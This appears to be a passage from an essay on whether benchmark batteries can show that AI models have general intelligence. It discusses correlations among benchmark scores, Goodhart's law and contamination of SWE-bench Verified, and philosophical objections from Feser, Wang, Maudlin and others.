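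The argument from a battery relies only on the correlations between people's test scores, so psychologists don't have to settle why the scores correlate. But the explanation matters when the argument is applied to machines. If people's scores correlate because of how children develop, there is no particular reason to expect the same in a system that didn't develop that way.

Psychologists use intelligence tests to rank people who all have general intelligence in the sense that matters for AGI. Someone with a very low IQ score can usually still find her way around a new town, follow a joke and learn a card game. Psychologists never had to design a test to distinguish her from something with no general intelligence.

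The two fields also use "general intelligence" differently. Krakauer points out that in psychology it refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related objection, that the *Nature* article moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same.

### Correlations among AI models

Krakauer treated AI models as if they were people taking a set of tests. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores were available. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82.

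His main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks: MMLU, two sets of mathematics problems, a programming test and a set of difficult science questions. A single factor explains 90% of the variation in these scores. If scores on the five tests were uncorrelated, it would explain only about 20%.

Much of this similarity arises because newer AI models do better on nearly everything. Similarly, modern cars have both better brakes and better stereos than cars from 1970, so the two correlate across model years, even though good brakes don't make a stereo sound better. Krakauer corrected for this by subtracting the average improvement over time, and also by comparing only AI models from the same period.

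| Models compared | Number | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 90% |
| All, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

A strong common factor remains after the correction. Krakauer also cites a larger study, of 591 models, in which Ilić and Gignac found that a common factor explained 66% of the variation. They preferred to call it "achievement" because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than reasoning about new problems.

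Krakauer thinks the factor weakened in 2024 because companies began to build more specialised models, such as ones for long chains of reasoning. That is plausible, but seven models in each period are too few to be sure. His figure for the period after September 2024, 64% on a battery of four benchmarks, comes from only four models, and none of his statistical tests confirmed a second factor.

He also argues that the common factor hides trade-offs, such as between knowledge and programming. After he removed it, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the method would produce almost the same average without any trade-offs. The five benchmarks contribute about equally to the common factor, so removing it leaves each model with five scores that add up to roughly zero. A positive score on one benchmark then requires negative scores on others,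 which forces the average correlation to about −1/4. The negative average therefore isn't evidence of trade-offs, though the pattern of which benchmarks still correlate positively may be informative.

These results give the premise about machines some support. If one model beats another on MMLU, it will probably also beat it at mathematics. But all five benchmarks consist of short problems that a computer can mark, so their correlations are little evidence of whether a high scorer could run a six-month project. As with people, the method also can't detect an ability if every model tested has the same amount of it. For example, it would miss the ability to remember last week's conversations if every model scored zero on it.

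### The same question in a person and a machine

A medical exam might ask for the symptoms of a rare disease. A doctor who knows the answer usually learned it during years of training that also taught her to examine patients, so her answer is evidence of those skills too. A language model may have learned the same list from textbooks without learning to notice when a patient is hiding a symptom, so its answer may show only that it was trained on medical texts.

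Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a general reason for this difference. People start life with fairly similar abilities, so anyone who can do much more than others of the same age has probably learned faster. The original IQ formula used this idea. It divided a child's mental age by her actual age and multiplied the result by 100, so an eight-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old had an IQ of 125.

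Computer systems start with very different levels of skill. Suppose two programs both score 85 on a test, but one scored 84 when its programmers finished it and the other scored 5. The second program has gained 80 points by learning, compared with one point for the first. Wang concludes that a high score measures a machine's skill but not its ability to learn, which he thinks is closer to what people mean by intelligence.

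Testers can check whether a machine's score on one test predicts its performance elsewhere. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' scores on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, where people choose between models' answers, and with their results on practical tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. Models that did better on the puzzles often didn't do better on the other measures. The mismatch with LMArena proves little, since people may prefer an answer because it is friendly or well laid out. The mismatch with practical tasks is more worrying. It doesn't contradict Krakauer, who used different benchmarks, but it suggests that how strongly scores correlate depends heavily on which tests one picks.

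Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to measure generality directly instead of intelligence, as average performance over a wide range of tasks. They would also look at how success falls as tasks get harder. For example, two systems might each solve 80 of 100 tasks. If one fails only the 20 hardest, a user can predict fairly well how it will do on the next task. If the other's failures are scattered among easy and hard tasks, a user can predict much less from its average. Tracking difficulty this way would be a useful addition to most batteries, but somebody still has to choose the range of tasks and decide how much each one counts, so the problem of omissions remains.

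### Goodhart's law and SWE-bench Verified

A system may have seen the answers in contaminated training data. A broader problem is that once people aim for a measure, it becomes a worse guide to what they originally wanted to know. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Rohrer imagines a company that judges safety by the number of reported injuries, where the simplest way to get a perfect record is to do no work.

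AI developers can raise a score without cheating, by training on similar problems or by trying many versions of a model and keeping the best. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each one's score up or down by two points. On average, the best of the 20 will score nearly four points above its true level. Developers have more reason to do this if a high score entitles them to announce that they have built AGI.

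The best-documented example of both problems is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. The model reads a description of a fault or a missing feature, then changes the project's code. It passes if the new code passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

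OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One problem, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description didn't specify.

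Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the full set. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time. The real limit could be lower, because the engineers didn't examine the other 362 problems.

Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't mention. In its private reasoning, the model recalled roughly which software version had introduced the setting. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. However, the model may not have solved all of them from memory.

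OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns about each problem, to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced original solutions or exact details of some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for that and reviewed the worst cases by hand.

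OpenAI competes with the makers of two of these models, but it reported the same fault in its own. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which draws on a separate review, also labels the benchmark "Flawed". The models may still be good at programming, but their scores on this benchmark are no longer good evidence of it, just as an exam mark is poor evidence of what a student knows if she has already seen the paper.

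### Keeping the questions secret

A partial remedy is to write new questions and keep them private. OpenAI recommends this and gives its own GDPval benchmark as an example, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers mark the results. But a developer can still train on imitations of private questions, and a tester who sends the questions to a commercial model also sends them to the company that runs it.

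Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. After the audit, OpenAI advised developers to use another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and withdrew its advice. An automated review with human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and a team of engineers identified 249.

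Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks, amounting to at least 7.7% of all the tasks. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass, which means faults can raise a score as well as lower it.

Outsiders could not have discovered any of this if the tasks had been secret. It would be better to let independent auditors inspect private questions before anyone uses them, and to publish the questions once they are no longer in use. That would deal with faulty marking and most contamination. Guarding against training on imitations would also require some tasks of a kind the developer didn't expect, such as the jobs that Ng wants judges to invent.

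### The evidence we accept for other people

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks would reply, much as Turing did, that nobody applies such strict standards to people. We credit a colleague with intelligence without asking whether she has seen similar problems before. No single conversation proves she is intelligent, but the evidence builds up, and they think it should count the same way for a machine.

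They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of ability, and use clear cases instead of a precise threshold to show what is sufficient. People have it, while a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at sums. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability, because no person has all of these. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* makes a similar point by comparing early language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was general-purpose despite being slow and unreliable by later standards.

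Johnson explains that Chen and colleagues grade the evidence on three levels. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, the expert level includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman level includes revolutionary scientific discoveries. They conclude that current models have reached the first two levels and that it would be unfair to demand the third. As Chen puts it, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

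Their answers to common objections follow the same pattern. Models invent facts, but people also have false memories. Some critics claim that models don't understand the world, but models can correctly predict what happens when someone drops a glass or a pillow on a tiled floor, according to ZDNet Korea. Models need far more examples than children do, but a player who took ten years to become a chess master plays as well as one who took a single year.

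This is a serious argument, and its main strength is the variety of the evidence. A hidden shortcut could explain any one success, but separate shortcuts are less likely to explain every success when a single model conducts conversations, writes programs and solves new mathematics problems. Astra's results on the private ARC-AGI-3 games came seven months later and are better evidence than most of the exam results available in February, because developers couldn't have found those games on the web.

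But a language model was trained on a large part of what people have written, and this one big advantage could explain many of its successes at once. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued more generally on Daily Nous that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we should use everything we know, including how the behaviour came about. In his example, a quick look in an ordinary shop is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but a shopper who knew that many people had been making convincing imitations would have to check more carefully.

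Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can be weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person, but it is still evidence. Testers can look for stronger evidence by giving the machine tasks that its training data would not have prepared it for. Maudlin goes further and says that output alone could never persuade him, because a lookup table could in principle produce it. Like Block's version of that objection, this works better against defining intelligence by output than against treating output as evidence of it.

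Experts' opinions help only a little. In a March 2025 survey mentioned by ZDNet Korea, 76% of the leading AI researchers surveyed thought that making current systems bigger was unlikely to produce human-level AI. They were judging one method of building AGI, not whether any existing system met a particular definition, and the models have changed a great deal since then.

### Fool's gold

Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects the *Nature* argument because of how it defines intelligence. He thinks the definition is circular, because it explains intelligence as the ability to do cognitive tasks, and "cognitive" normally means requiring intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, because a definition based on what a system can do will count an imitation of intelligence as the real thing, just as a miner who defined gold as a yellow metal could "prove"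 that his pyrite was gold.

Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one to another, and he treats mathematics and language as results of that ability. He argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, so they can produce at most a convincing simulation of intelligence. In his comparison, Penn and Teller may invent ever better tricks, but nobody who knows how stage magic works would wonder whether it had become real magic. He therefore denies that deciding whether computers are intelligent requires weighing evidence.

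The charge of circularity is the easiest to answer, because a battery lists its tasks and researchers can run it without first defining "cognitive". The gold example is also a weaker objection than it seems. Chemists distinguish gold from pyrite with further tests, such as measuring its density or its reaction to acid, and an imitation that passed every possible test would be gold. If pyrite can satisfy a definition of gold, the definition needs more tests, and so does a battery that a system without general intelligence can pass.

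Feser would answer that intelligence is different, because no amount of behaviour can supply meaning. But the comparison with stage magic assumes the point in dispute. We know that sleight of hand isn't magic because we know how the performer does it and that nothing supernatural is involved. Nobody has a comparable account of how a brain produces understanding, so it is hard to be certain that a computer leaves out the essential part. Philosophers also disagree about whether simulating thought is more like simulating a storm, which makes nobody wet, or simulating a calculation, which gives a real answer.

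Feser's objection applies equally to every test in every battery, so no result could count against it. One reader of his blog pointed out that a machine able to do any human job, or to make revolutionary discoveries unaided, would have enormous effects whether or not it was really intelligent. That machine would be an AGI by Gubrud's original definition. Whether it understands anything is a different question, which a battery can't settle without a theory of understanding.

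### Intelligence as adaptation

Wang's objection is easier to test. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, which means handling new problems without enough knowledge or time to solve them perfectly. By this definition, the two chess masters in the *Nature* article are equally skilled, but the one who needed only a year to reach that level is probably more intelligent. Chen and colleagues used the example to argue that slow learning doesn't matter, but Wang thinks intelligence is about how fast one learns.

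Wang distinguishes systems by how their abilities change. An ordinary program always performs the same way. A typical machine-learning system improves only during training. A fully adaptive system, like the one he has tried to build, would keep learning for as long as it ran. Most language models belong to the second group, since their weights stay the same after release. They can adapt within a session, but they usually lose what they learned when it ends.

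Wang would test a system repeatedly and look at how its score changes, an approach Wang thinks overlaps with Chollet's. Suppose one system scores 90 out of 100 on an unfamiliar job on its first day and again two months later, while another improves from 40 to 85. The first would rank higher on a static battery on both dates, but the second would rank higher under Wang's approach. However, the first system could gain at most ten points, so its flat score may partly reflect the limits of the test.

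He doesn't expect any one test to settle whether a system is intelligent, since every test must use particular problems and will favour some systems. He also thinks it would be pointless to give human problems to a robot whose senses were quite different from ours. If so, an intelligent machine could fail a battery based on human abilities, just as an unintelligent one could pass it.

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, also defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and describes an AGI as an artificial scientist. A scientist has to decide what is worth finding out, design experiments, and change her mind when they fail. A system that only answered questions would not qualify, however good its answers were. Bennett disagrees with the idea, which underlies Legg and Hutter's formula, that the shortest explanation is the best guide to new cases. He prefers the "weakest"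 one, which fits the known examples while ruling out as little else as possible. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest explanation worked on new cases between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. The problems were very simple, so these results don't show that the same rule would produce an artificial scientist.

Wang's and Bennett's definitions suggest that a battery would be stronger if it included work that lasts for months and requires the system to build on what it has learned. Doing well at such work would greatly weaken their objection but would not affect Feser's.

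### Repairing a test and moving the bar

According to ZDNet Korea's summary, Chen and colleagues also accuse critics of moving the goalposts by retreating a little after each success and then predicting that AI will fail at the next stage. They consider this more a determination to keep doubting than a scientific theory.

It is sometimes fair to accuse critics of raising the bar. Someone who would once have accepted an olympiad gold medal as proof of general intelligence, and now asks for a discovery as important as relativity, has set a standard that almost nobody could meet. But a critic may be right to replace a faulty test, and doing so need not raise the bar. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after finding that some of its tests rejected correct programs, which would be unfair to human programmers too.

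A human baseline helps to distinguish improving a test from raising the standard. If the people who passed the old test would also pass the new one, the standard for people hasn't risen, even if machines now fail. Follow-up questions about a Winograd schema meet this condition, because anyone who understands why the trophy won't fit in the suitcase can answer them. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't meet it, so using that exam instead of MMLU to define AGI would raise the standard.

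A series of different critics can also easily look like one critic who keeps changing his mind. Wang asked for adaptation in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and current models haven't clearly met that standard. Feser hasn't changed his position either, since he never accepted that a score could show intelligence.

People who believe that AGI has arrived can also move the bar, by lowering it. For example, the test in Barnett's question became easier to pass when its minimum score for each MMLU subject was dropped, even though that rule was faulty. Marcus and Brundage avoided some of these arguments by agreeing on their ten tasks and the number required before anyone knew what the models of 2027 could do. Critics and supporters of the *Nature* argument could do the same by naming the result that would change their minds before the next model is tested.
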